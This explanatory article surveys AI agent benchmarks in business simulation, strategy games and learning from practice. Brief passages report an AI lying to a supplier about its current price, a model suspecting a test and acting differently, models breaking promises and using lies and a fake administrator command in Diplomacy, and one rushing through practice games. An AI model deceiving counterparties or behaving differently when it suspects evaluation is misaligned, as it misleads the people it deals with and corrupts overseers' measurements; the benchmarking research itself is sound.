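| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
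| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 0 |

The three models that made money in their best runs did so in different ways. Claude Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers until the final week and continued to revise its plan. GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest, then gradually ran the business down and had no customers left by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early and built a large customer base, but became passive once it had a cash reserve and lost all its customers around the middle of the simulation.

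Letting a company decline can make sense when the game has a known end, because payments after day 500 don't count toward the score. It made much less sense for Opus 4.8, which still had months left to earn money.

The rule-based baseline, which keeps its prices fixed, directs its advertising and targeted product development at a few groups of customers. This helps because the simulated competitor quickly catches up with general improvements but is slower to copy those made for a particular group. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on targeted improvements, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

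The models that lost to this simple program were at a disadvantage. The program's settings came out of many trials, whereas a model has to learn how the market works during a single run, when mistakes can put the company out of business. The result shows that a simple, steady policy can make a lot of money in this market, but not that an experienced manager starting with no more information than the models would have found that policy.

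Even the baseline program earned less than 1% of the most a company could earn, which Chen and colleagues roughly estimate at $2.2 billion. They reached that figure by adding up what every customer group could pay at the highest prices it would accept, which no manager could know in advance.

The study also compared the stronger models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with three that went bankrupt in every run. The stronger two spent more of their advertising money on the channels that worked best for each group of customers, and in the first few weeks they were much better at forecasting how much cash they would have a month later. These are plausible reasons for their success, but the bankrupt models probably did most things worse. A third measure, how often the word "if" appeared in a model's notes, is a very indirect sign of planning.

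The CEO-Bench study predates GPT-6 Astra. On Vending-Bench 2, Astra made about 60% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a current model might well beat CEO-Bench's baseline.

### Doing too little

The "meltdown" loops of the first Vending-Bench have become rarer among the best models, but passivity remains a common problem. In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 decided early to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Caution is reasonable when bankruptcy ends the run, but a company that does little still has to pay its bills. Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, yet even in its best run it lost 96% of its starting money.

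The scaffold can also make a model more passive. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted less often and earned less in Claude Code and Codex, and Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering were the cause.

A model may also hold back because it suspects a test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recalled details of the paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates sales. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and customer complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly. The model was partly right, since the designers did build in supplier failures and complaints, but its suspicion didn't help it make money. Its low score may be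 a poor guide to how it would treat a supplier it believed was real.

Andon Labs has since tried the same idea with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models think up their own businesses and sell to real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All fifteen lost money. One, which sold funeral programmes with same-day delivery, made two sales and lost $503.

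GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, mainly because it spent little. Few new businesses make a profit in their first three days, so ranking by profit over that period favours whoever invests least. The result doesn't show that Astra's strategy was good or that the others' strategies were bad.

### What the final balance leaves out

In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers. Chen and colleagues point out that such a supplier may reward promises that no real business would believe. Andon Labs found that in one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per can of soda and had failed to get a lower price from its supplier. It then told a different supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched this invented price.

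Bluffs sometimes work on real wholesalers too, but a real wholesaler has costs to cover and may know what its rivals charge. If a simulated one gives in too easily, a high score partly measures willingness to lie. However, Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra came first without ever lying to suppliers. CEO-Bench avoids most of this problem because fixed rules, rather than a language model, decide almost everything that happens. But those rules reduce product quality to a single number, so the agent can't win by having a good idea for a new product.

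Profit also depends on skills other than strategy. To run the company in CEO-Bench well, an agent has to write database queries, estimate how many customers will cancel and forecast cash. A human chief executive has analysts for this. A model that chooses a bad price may have misjudged the market, or it may have made a mistake in a query and then reasoned sensibly from a wrong number. Researchers could separate these two causes by giving every model the same finished analysis each week and seeing which still lose money.

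Small differences between models mean little because each score comes from only a few runs. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, but Andon Labs gives margins of error of more than $1,000 for both. Ranking models by their best run also leaves out the risk of failure. On CEO-Bench, that ranking puts GPT-5.6 Sol well ahead of Qwen 3.7 Max, although Sol went bankrupt twice and Qwen never did.

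### How time horizons can rise while companies fail

These results need not conflict with METR's finding that the best models can complete tasks that take people a working week. The 500 days in CEO-Bench are simulated, and the agent makes its decisions once a week, so a person who spent an hour on each simulated week would finish the game in about 72 hours. That is longer than the time horizon of any model METR has measured, so the failures would not be surprising even if running a company were exactly like programming.

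Running a simulated business is quite different from programming, because by the time the agent in CEO-Bench learns about a mistake, other decisions and changes in the market have often obscured the cause. METR's tasks also have a set standard for success, whereas a business can always make more money. A model could run a company competently and still look weak next to a program tuned to the same market.

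Training may widen the difference, since reinforcement learning suits tasks that a program can check quickly. A run of Vending-Bench 2 cost $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. All the decisions in a run lead to one final balance, so training on such runs would be an expensive way to learn which decisions were good.

When Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation to 50 days, no model finished with more money than it started with. They conclude that models struggle to coordinate decisions even towards a short-term goal. If so, length isn't the main difficulty, and longer time horizons alone won't solve it. But a subscription company may be unable to earn back its early spending in seven weeks, just as the baker's subscription loses money for months even when it is a good business. Running the rule-based baseline for the same 50 days would show whether a profit was possible.

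## Playing strategy games against opponents

The simulated competitor in CEO-Bench follows a formula, but a real one would also think about what the agent will do next. If the baker's new rival believes her savings will run out by Christmas, he has a reason to keep his bread cheap until she closes. If he believes she can last two years, the same price war only costs him money. Her best move depends on his, which depends on what he believes about her, so signing a long lease might be worthwhile just because he would see it.

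Games let researchers test this kind of reasoning, because they come with opponents, fixed rules and a clear result.

### A ten-round game

Two players choose at the same moment whether to attack or do nothing. If either attacks, the game ends. If neither does, they play another round, up to a maximum of ten. Both players rank the possible endings in the same way:

1. I attack and the other player does nothing.
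2. Neither of us ever attacks.
3. We both attack.
4. I do nothing and the other player attacks.

Backward induction means finding the best play by starting with the last round and working back to the first. In round ten, if the opponent holds back, a player gets the best ending by attacking and the second-best by holding back. If the opponent attacks, the player gets the third-best ending by attacking and the worst by holding back. Attacking is better either way, so both players attack.

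In round nine, both players can foresee that peace will only lead to a mutual attack in round ten, which is the third-best ending. Attacking a peaceful opponent in round nine gives the best ending, and attacking an aggressive one still avoids the worst, so both players attack. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so the players attack each other in round one, even though both would prefer peace to a mutual attack.

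The argument works only if the players know which round is the last. Otherwise they have no known endpoint to reason back from, and a player can hope that holding back today will keep the peace.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) on this game and some variations. Each model played 20 games under each condition. The games never lasted more than ten rounds, but the models were told this under only one condition.

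| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown, public messages allowed | 42.5% |
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81% |
| Two players, length known to be ten rounds | 100% |

Sonnet changed the most. With two players and an unknown length, all of its games stayed peaceful, and it reasoned that attacking would give up a long run of good rounds for a single better one. When it was told the length, all of its games ended in an attack. Gemini explicitly worked back from round ten to round one and concluded that it should attack from the start.

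The models didn't follow this logic perfectly. Backward induction predicts that both players attack in the first round, but a quarter of the games of known length continued past the first round, and in 28 of the 80 games only one player attacked.

The argument also has a hidden assumption, which is that only the ending counts. Suppose instead that players earn points every round: 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent, 4 each for peace, 2 each for a mutual attack and 0 for being the only one who holds back. In round nine, attacking a peaceful opponent earns 5 and ends the game. Holding back earns 4, plus 2 for the mutual attack in round ten. If *q* is the probability that the opponent holds back in round nine, then holding back is better when

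6*q* > 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is more than two thirds. Two players who trust each other this much can keep the peace for nine rounds and earn 38 points each, whereas a mutual attack in round one earns them 2.

Chupilkin's prompt gave the ranking without numbers, so it was unclear which version of the game the models were playing. A model that called attack the only rational choice had recognised a famous argument but may not have checked that it applied.

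### Programs built for one game

Specialised programs matched or surpassed strong human players in several games before 2023. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Pluribus beat professionals at multiplayer poker in 2019. In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language.

These results show that computers can plan against opponents and handle hidden information. They are much weaker evidence about general models, because each program could play only the game its developers built it for. AlphaGo and Pluribus improved by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, which is possible only where a computer can simulate the whole game quickly, so the baker can't prepare for her price war in the same way.

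Cicero looks closer to a general model because it contained a language model, but it also needed a separate planning algorithm and extensive training on records of human games (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). The paper cites a later analysis which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, not better communication.

### Negotiation and broken promises in Diplomacy

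In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the period before the First World War. They exchange messages, then submit their orders at the same time, and their promises are not binding. Capturing a well-defended territory usually takes help from another player, so players have to cooperate with rivals they may later betray.

Duffy and colleagues built a scaffold that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. The scaffold describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. The tested model always plays France, and six copies of a small model, Devstral Small, play the other powers. Each tested model plays 20 games that end by the game year 1925. Its score is the sum of the years it survives, the number of territories called supply centres it holds at the end, and a bonus for winning early.

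OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weakest model scored 29.4. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The score measures how well they beat a weak opponent, so a model could do well without being able to deceive a competent human player or detect that player's deception.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Small models wasted many turns ordering their armies to stay put. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to demand aggressive play, Devstral Small went from winning 3 of 10 games as France to winning 9. A model's low score with a plain prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how well it could play with some advice.

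A full game uses a lot of text, and its result depends partly on luck, so Duffy and colleagues also do "critical state analysis". They save the position at an important moment and replay just that phase 30 to 120 times while varying one thing, such as the prompt. This takes about one eightieth as much text as the same number of full games.

In one such experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to change their minds. Lies and apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these and shifted relations more than twice as far. Another small model, Mistral Small, played all the other powers, so people might respond differently. Replaying one phase also can't show whether the improved relations would have helped Turkey win.

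The researchers also found that models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. Models broke most of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack, but kept most of their promises to stay out of the way. Some broken promises may have been mistakes rather than deception. Models gave invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time, and a failure to act counted as a broken promise even if the model meant to help but wrote the wrong order.

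### Estimating who is winning in Civilization V

In the Civilization series, players develop a society over thousands of years and can win in several ways, including conquest, science, culture and diplomacy. Two research groups have independently built tests called CivBench, one on Civilization V and one on Civilization VI.

The main problem for a tester is that a game lasts hundreds of turns but produces only one winner. With eight equally strong players, each should win about 6 games out of 50, but could easily win anywhere from 2 to 11 by chance. A player twice as likely to win as the others would average about 12. Even 50 long games can therefore fail to distinguish an average player from a much better one.

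*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each game of Civilization V by estimating every player's chance of victory on every turn. The researchers trained statistical models to make these estimates from 23 features of the game, such as technology, production and votes, using records of who eventually won. They then averaged each player's estimates over a game, giving later turns more weight.

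Given a turn from an eventual winner and one from an eventual loser, the chosen estimator gave the winner the higher chance of winning 86.5% of the time. The game's own score was higher for the winner 82.5% of the time and was poor at predicting victories other than conquest. The estimates became more accurate as games went on, and different statistical methods ranked the players in nearly the same order.

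The method can still undervalue long-term planning, because a player who quietly prepares a late victory can look weak for most of the game. In 146 of 551 games, the player with the strongest estimates over the game did not win, and the researchers had to correct the standings. The correction helps if the plan succeeds, but a good plan that narrowly fails may still get little credit.

Seven language models played 307 games. They chose goals, technologies and policies, while the game's built-in AI moved the units. The researchers compared players using Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two players have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the first player's expected score is

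1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The built-in AI had a rating of 1500. Four combinations of model and scaffold came out level with it, the best being Kimi-K2.5 with 1503, and none was consistently better. A version of the built-in AI with neutral settings and randomly chosen technologies and policies had 1339. By the formula, Kimi would finish ahead of it about 72% of the time. The models' strategic choices clearly helped, then, but no more than rules that volunteers had refined for over a decade.

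Most models changed their main goal two to six times per game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI. The models usually changed goals when they were already losing, which may mean they respond to trouble instead of anticipating it. The scaffold affected results here too. Kimi-K2.5 gained 67 points when a weaker model summarised the situation for it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 99.

### Overlooked rivals in Civilization VI

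*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) has models play all of Civilization VI themselves, including moving the units. A model has 76 tools and receives only the information it queries. A human player notices a rival's growing army or score without trying, but a model has to check for it.

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 played a total of 23 games against the built-in AI and won three, all on the easier of two scenarios. Twenty-three games are too few to rank the models, so the researchers looked at how they played.

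The instructions recommended checking every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but the models checked only once every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in 8 of them the model did not check during that time. Wilkinson also describes a game in which a model spent 50 turns trying to stop one rival and overlooked a diplomatic victory.

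The models also often failed to carry out their plans. Andrews and colleagues took commitments from the models' diaries, such as founding a second city, and checked whether the models fulfilled them within ten turns. The completion rate ranged from 48% to 66%, with partly completed commitments counted as half. The models may have abandoned some commitments for good reasons, and the measure doesn't separate these cases from forgetting. The missed checks are stronger evidence of a failure, because looking takes little effort and the danger was real, but nobody knows whether the models could have prevented those defeats if they had looked.

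*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in an open-source game like Civilization. When an agent plans everything at once, an approaching army tends to make it neglect slow investments such as granaries and marketplaces. The paper's scaffold writes a separate plan for each area, so an emergency changes the military plan and leaves the others alone. An agent using this scaffold developed its cities significantly better than five other agents did. As with the missed checks, part of the remedy may be a better scaffold rather than a more capable model.

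### Games that nobody has played before

A model may play a well-known game well because it was trained on thousands of pages of advice about it. Fixed tests also stop being useful once the best models do equally well on them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using a program that generates new two-player betting games.

In one of them, the deck has eight cards and each player gets three. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. High cards are good, except that each king subtracts three points at the end. General knowledge of poker helps, but a model can't have memorised how to play this game.

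Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 such games. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats so that neither model benefited from a better position. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model, but its lead over GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 came last, at 2.56 chips per game below average.

The gap between the best and worst models was largest in games where the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. It was 5 chips in the third of games where this mattered most, compared with 1.8 chips in the third where it mattered least. Much of the stronger models' advantage therefore seems to come from looking ahead better, although these games are short, with no more than about ten moves per player.

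Shadarevian and colleagues also compared models with perfect play in the 27 games that were small enough for a computer to solve. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Five leading models broke even against it, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. At least 99% of the GPT-6 Astra decisions that the researchers could score were as good as any alternative against an equilibrium opponent.

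A player that breaks even against perfect play can still be beaten. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against that strategy but loses every time to an opponent who notices the habit. The strongest models also tend to give the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting the top models' habits, but the true figure could be higher because their calculation assumes that the model plays the equilibrium strategy in the rest of its moves.

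Exploiting an opponent's habits is a separate skill. Models won 0.72 chips more per game when they had a written description of the opponent's strategy than when they had to guess it. On five solved games, GPT-5.4 gained all of the possible advantage against a strategy it knew and about 81% against one it didn't. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had almost no chance to learn how their opponent played.

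### When thinking takes time

In all the games so far, nothing changes while a player decides on a move. In a real conflict or a fast market, the situation changes while a model is still reasoning. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this with STAR, a two-player war game that models can play in turns or in real time. The table shows how often some of the models won.

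| Model | In turns | In real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B, non-reasoning version | 23% | 73% |
| Kimi-K2, non-reasoning version | 14% | 34% |

The two columns cover somewhat different sets of opponents, so the order of the models matters more than the exact percentages. Reasoning models win when the game pauses while they think, but often lose when it continues in real time. In a related comparison, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B took 492 actions per game, compared with 95 for the reasoning version.

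Speed also depends on the hardware and software that run a model. Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's good real-time results partly to a fast service. A company could therefore improve a model's real-time play by buying better computers, without improving its strategy.

*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of *Beyond All Reason*, a real-time strategy game in which players build up an economy and an army. This version pauses while a model computes its next actions, so the results reflect its decisions and not its speed. Models and people use the same interface and face the same built-in AI opponents. The best model was Gemini 3.7 Flash.

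| Type of match | Gemini, easiest level | Gemini, hardest level | People, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Two against two | 83% | 20% | 100% |
| Three against four | 17% | 0% | 80% |
| Four players, each alone | 20% | 0% | 70% |

People played only ten games of each kind and models played thirty. Winning seven games out of ten is compatible with a true win rate between about 35% and 93%, and losing all thirty with a rate of up to about 12%. The gap in the hardest four-player games is therefore real, though its size is uncertain. Gemini did much worse when it had several opponents or was on the smaller team, even at the easiest level.

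The study didn't test the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The scaffold also had a large effect on the results. At the middle level of one-against-one matches, Gemini won 43% of games with the full scaffold but only 7% when it couldn't command units in groups. A better model or a better scaffold might close much of the gap.

*From Winning to Understanding* (2026) tested six models on the older real-time game *Red Alert* and found that none was best at everything. A model could manage its economy well and still coordinate its army badly.

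### Ratings and human players

An evaluator has to decide what to compare a model with, and the tests above make different choices.

| Test | Opponents | Reference for judging the model |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Copies of a small model | Other models |
| Civilization V | Other models and the built-in AI | The built-in AI |
| Civilization VI | The built-in AI | Winning or losing |
| GENSTRAT | Mostly other models | Other models and perfect play |
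| STAR | Other models | Other models |
| RTSGameBench | The built-in AI | People playing the same matches |

Only RTSGameBench includes human results, and in it people and models play against the same program rather than each other. Cicero played against people, but it was a specialised program.

Matches between models are easy to run and show which model is ahead, but not how far any of them is from people. Elo ratings predict results only from the differences between players' ratings, so adding 300 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. The same leaderboard could therefore come from models that are all far better or all far worse than a good human player.

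A few games against people would place human players on the same rating scale as the models. Suppose a model has a rating of 1200 and a strong human player beats it nine times out of ten. The formula then puts the player about 382 points higher, at 1582, which also gives an estimate of the gap between her and every other model on the leaderboard without further games. The estimate assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that anyone who beats the best model would also beat the rest. It also assumes that strength stays constant, but a person who plays the same model ten times will probably learn how it plays, and her tenth game may go much better than her first.

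## Testing whether strategy improves with practice

People usually handle an unfamiliar strategic problem badly at first and then improve. A baker may lose half her savings in her first price war, but she will know more going into a second. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and these normally stay fixed once the model is in use. An agent that loses its first game therefore starts the second with the same weights. It can carry lessons forward only as text, in notes it writes or in a summary of what has happened so far.

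An agent that learns well from practice could become good at a job it does poorly on the first day. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that such an agent would also be harder to test for dangerous abilities before release, because it could acquire them afterwards.

### Ten attempts at an obscure board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which an agent repeatedly plays the board game Earthborne Rangers, exploring a wilderness, dealing with creatures and obstacles, and pursuing missions. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good play. The game also consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that is bad at reading images can still do well.

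The player begins by building a deck of 24 cards, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. During play, creatures and obstacles cause fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so the same cards serve as the player's health, remaining time and resources.

An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 points per round and gets 5.3 rounds. In Epoch's July 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points per round and got 7.7 rounds. These figures fit the formula 24/(1 + *f*) for rounds per day, where *f* is the fatigue per round. A model that learned to avoid one point of fatigue per round would go from 7.7 rounds to 11.4. The models often took fatigue they could have avoided because they pursued objectives before dealing with the creatures around them.

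A playthrough covers five days in the game and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent gets ten playthroughs and is told that only the last two count, so it can use the first eight to explore. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it meets in the better of those two. The objectives include completing missions, for example. The agent has the rules, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but it must discover the objectives itself.

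Taking the better of two results favours erratic players. Someone who scores 8 or 14 with equal probability averages 11 per playthrough, but the better of their two scores averages 12.5.

### From flat scores to perfect ones

In the July tests, agents played 10 or 30 times and barely improved. They stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player had reached. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they played better from the start.

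The agents also made poor use of their practice. They could compare decks in the practice games without affecting their scores, but each model used one type of deck in at least half of those games, and some used no other. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the much older Opus 4.1. In a run of 30 playthroughs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games in a row as quickly as possible to get to the scored ones.

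Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests that they struggled both to work out a good strategy and to follow one. The guide was also part of the problem, since a later version with step-by-step instructions helped more.

One expert is a weak basis for comparing models with people. Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch recruited 15 people from the test makers' personal and professional networks. Their experience with games in general, and with this one, varied. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives or 50% for reaching 15. They used the same game engine as the agents and a similar text interface, and had as nearly as possible the same information. They could stop before the tenth playthrough if they declared in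 advance that their next two would count. Epoch excluded the two people who dropped out early.

The "median person" in this test is therefore the middle one of 13 paid volunteers, some of whom already knew the game. If the two who left were struggling, the human results are also slightly too high. The best score any person has reached is 21 out of 21.

GPT-6 Astra, released after the human tests, did much better than earlier models. Epoch AI reports that since then, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. According to Epoch's page of reports by Benjamin Ou, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts before the game's rules changed.

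### Banning the card that made it easy

Astra got its perfect scores by exploiting one card that lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human player in the study had used the card too, and Epoch accepts that this was legitimate. Earlier models had played it without realising how powerful it was. Epoch still banned the card in September 2026 because it wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game, not whether they find "one weird trick".

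The ban makes the comparison with people less fair, because the models now face a harder game. The human volunteers could use the card, while Astra's published score comes from games without it. The ban matters less for comparisons between models. When Epoch tried it on several other leading models, their scores did not change significantly, so the older results are probably still usable.

Banning the card makes sense in a test of learning, because a model that can get a perfect score as soon as it notices the card can't raise its score with further practice. But the original rules were arguably a better test of strategy, since finding a resource that avoids most of the usual struggle is also good strategy, and the test no longer gives credit for it.

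### Separating learning from skill

New models can play a game better than earlier ones without being better at learning it. According to Epoch, leading models could barely win the card game Slay the Spire, but within months they were winning over 90% of games at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. Because that improvement came from new models, it doesn't show that any one model improves with practice.

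To measure learning in Earthborne Rangers, Epoch also runs a short version with only two playthroughs, in which the agent knows that it must score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is

*L* = *S*₁₀ − *S*₂

where *S*₁₀ is the better of the last two scores in a run of ten playthroughs and *S*₂ is the better score in a run of two. A model that completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 3.

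In July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 is not among them, so its gain may have come from a non-standard version of the test. In one such version, a head agent can send up to four others to play practice games at the same time.

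Small learning scores may be due to chance because Epoch now runs each setting only five times. If a model's score typically varied by 2.5 objectives from run to run, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 objectives. Luck could easily produce a gain of two objectives but would be unlikely to produce a gain of five.

The human learning score measures something slightly different from the score for models. A person can't forget the game and start again with only two playthroughs, so Epoch subtracts the better of her first two scores from the better of her last two. Suppose she gets 3 and 5 objectives in her first two games and 10 and 12 in her last two, for a learning score of 7. She knew the early games didn't count and may have spent time exploring. If her better early score would have been 7 objectives had she tried only to score, the method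 used for models would have given her a learning score of 5.

Epoch read records of the human games and found nobody who treated the first games as throwaways. But a player can take a practice game seriously and still explore more than in a scored one. People new to the game also have more room to improve, since Epoch guesses that they would complete between 0 and 8 objectives the first time, usually towards the lower end. If Ou's comparison uses these two measures, it probably makes people look like somewhat faster learners than they are, and the remaining gap in learning between models and people may be smaller than it appears.

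### Notes and summaries as memory

An agent playing ten games produces far more text than a model can attend to at once. When the record reaches a set limit, the scaffold replaces it with a summary so that the model can continue. This step, called context compaction, happens several times in a single playthrough, and each time the agent loses any information that is in neither the summary nor its notes.

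Compacting early loses details sooner, but waiting means the model has to find what matters in a very long record. Epoch compared a limit of 250,000 tokens with one of about 90% of each model's maximum. The table shows how much each model's score changed with the lower limit.

| Model | Effect of the lower limit, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
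| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

For GPT-5.5, the difference is 2.8 of the 21 objectives. Several of the October models gained about that much from eight practice games, so a tester who picked the wrong limit could hide all the benefit of practice.

In August, Epoch began running every model at both limits and reporting the better result, which tends to overstate a model's ability because the results are noisy. Testing at both limits became too expensive, so in September Epoch settled on 250,000 tokens for all models except the Claude Fable series, which keeps the higher limit. A new model from another family would now score too low if it needed a long record.

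GPT-6 Astra also did much worse on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its notes. The difference was largest at the low reasoning setting, where ARC Prize measured scores of 17.5% with notes alone and 98% when the scaffold preserved Astra's reasoning and used compaction. Astra kept careful notes, recording positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented for each game.

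With the better memory, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public. By this measure Astra already learns new games more efficiently than people, but the games are short. People attempted about nine in 90 minutes, so a player has much less to remember than in ten rounds of Earthborne Rangers.

Epoch hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review its test in July. The auditors praised the game as "extremely well constructed" but thought the setup held back the models' learning. They found that agents left contradictions in their notes, which they filled with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies.

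The auditors suggested turning off notes or compaction to find out what the agents' memory contributed. Epoch considered turning off both impractical because the record fills up so often, and used the two-playthrough version instead. Agents in that version rely much less on notes and summaries but still have them, so a learning score can't show which kind of memory helped. The auditors also wanted many more playthroughs. Epoch tried 18 but gave up because the extra ones cost a lot and had little effect.

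Epoch rejected the other suggestions. It would not force agents to reorganise their notes or warn them before each compaction, because it regards managing notes and coping with compaction as part of the ability being tested. It found the case for using one compaction method for all models compelling, but kept each provider's own method because customers are likely to use it. It concedes that the test probably doesn't show the most that models could learn. Epoch's version suits a company that wants to know whether an ordinary agent will improve if left alone. Someone worried about what an agent could learn with a carefully designed memory would need something closer to the auditors' version.

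### Learning during a day of work

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), from the AI research division of TikTok's parent company, measures learning within a single long task. It has 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, software engineering, mathematical proof and games. Experts would need an estimated 57 hours per task on average, and each agent gets at least 12 hours. The agent can test its work on its own computer any number of times. It can also submit the work to a separate judge, which scores it on hidden criteria and returns feedback.

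The table shows the average of each model's best score so far, out of 100, after different amounts of time.

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

All five models kept improving, but more and more slowly. The researchers found that the averages closely follow the curve

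*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time spent, *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and *β* sets how suddenly the improvement comes. It is a logistic curve with the logarithm of time in place of time. Drawing it through Opus 4.8's three scores in the table gives a ceiling of about 55, half of which the model reaches in the first 47 minutes. The same curve predicts a score of about 53 after 24 hours, so a second 12 hours would add only about two points.

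Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the run to within one point, which is useful for deciding how long to leave an agent running. The evidence for this exact formula is weaker, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The formula also describes only averages over many tasks. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly.

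A rising best score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because more attempts tend to produce a higher best score by chance. The researchers therefore tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, comparing 12 hours of continuous work on each task with six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous runs kept everything, while the separate attempts started with everything erased and only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so experience helped, but the restarts still achieved 84% of the continuous score.

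Opus 4.8 also scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours when it could keep a million tokens of context instead of 200,000. In Earthborne Rangers, the same model had done slightly better with the lower limit. The best context limit therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

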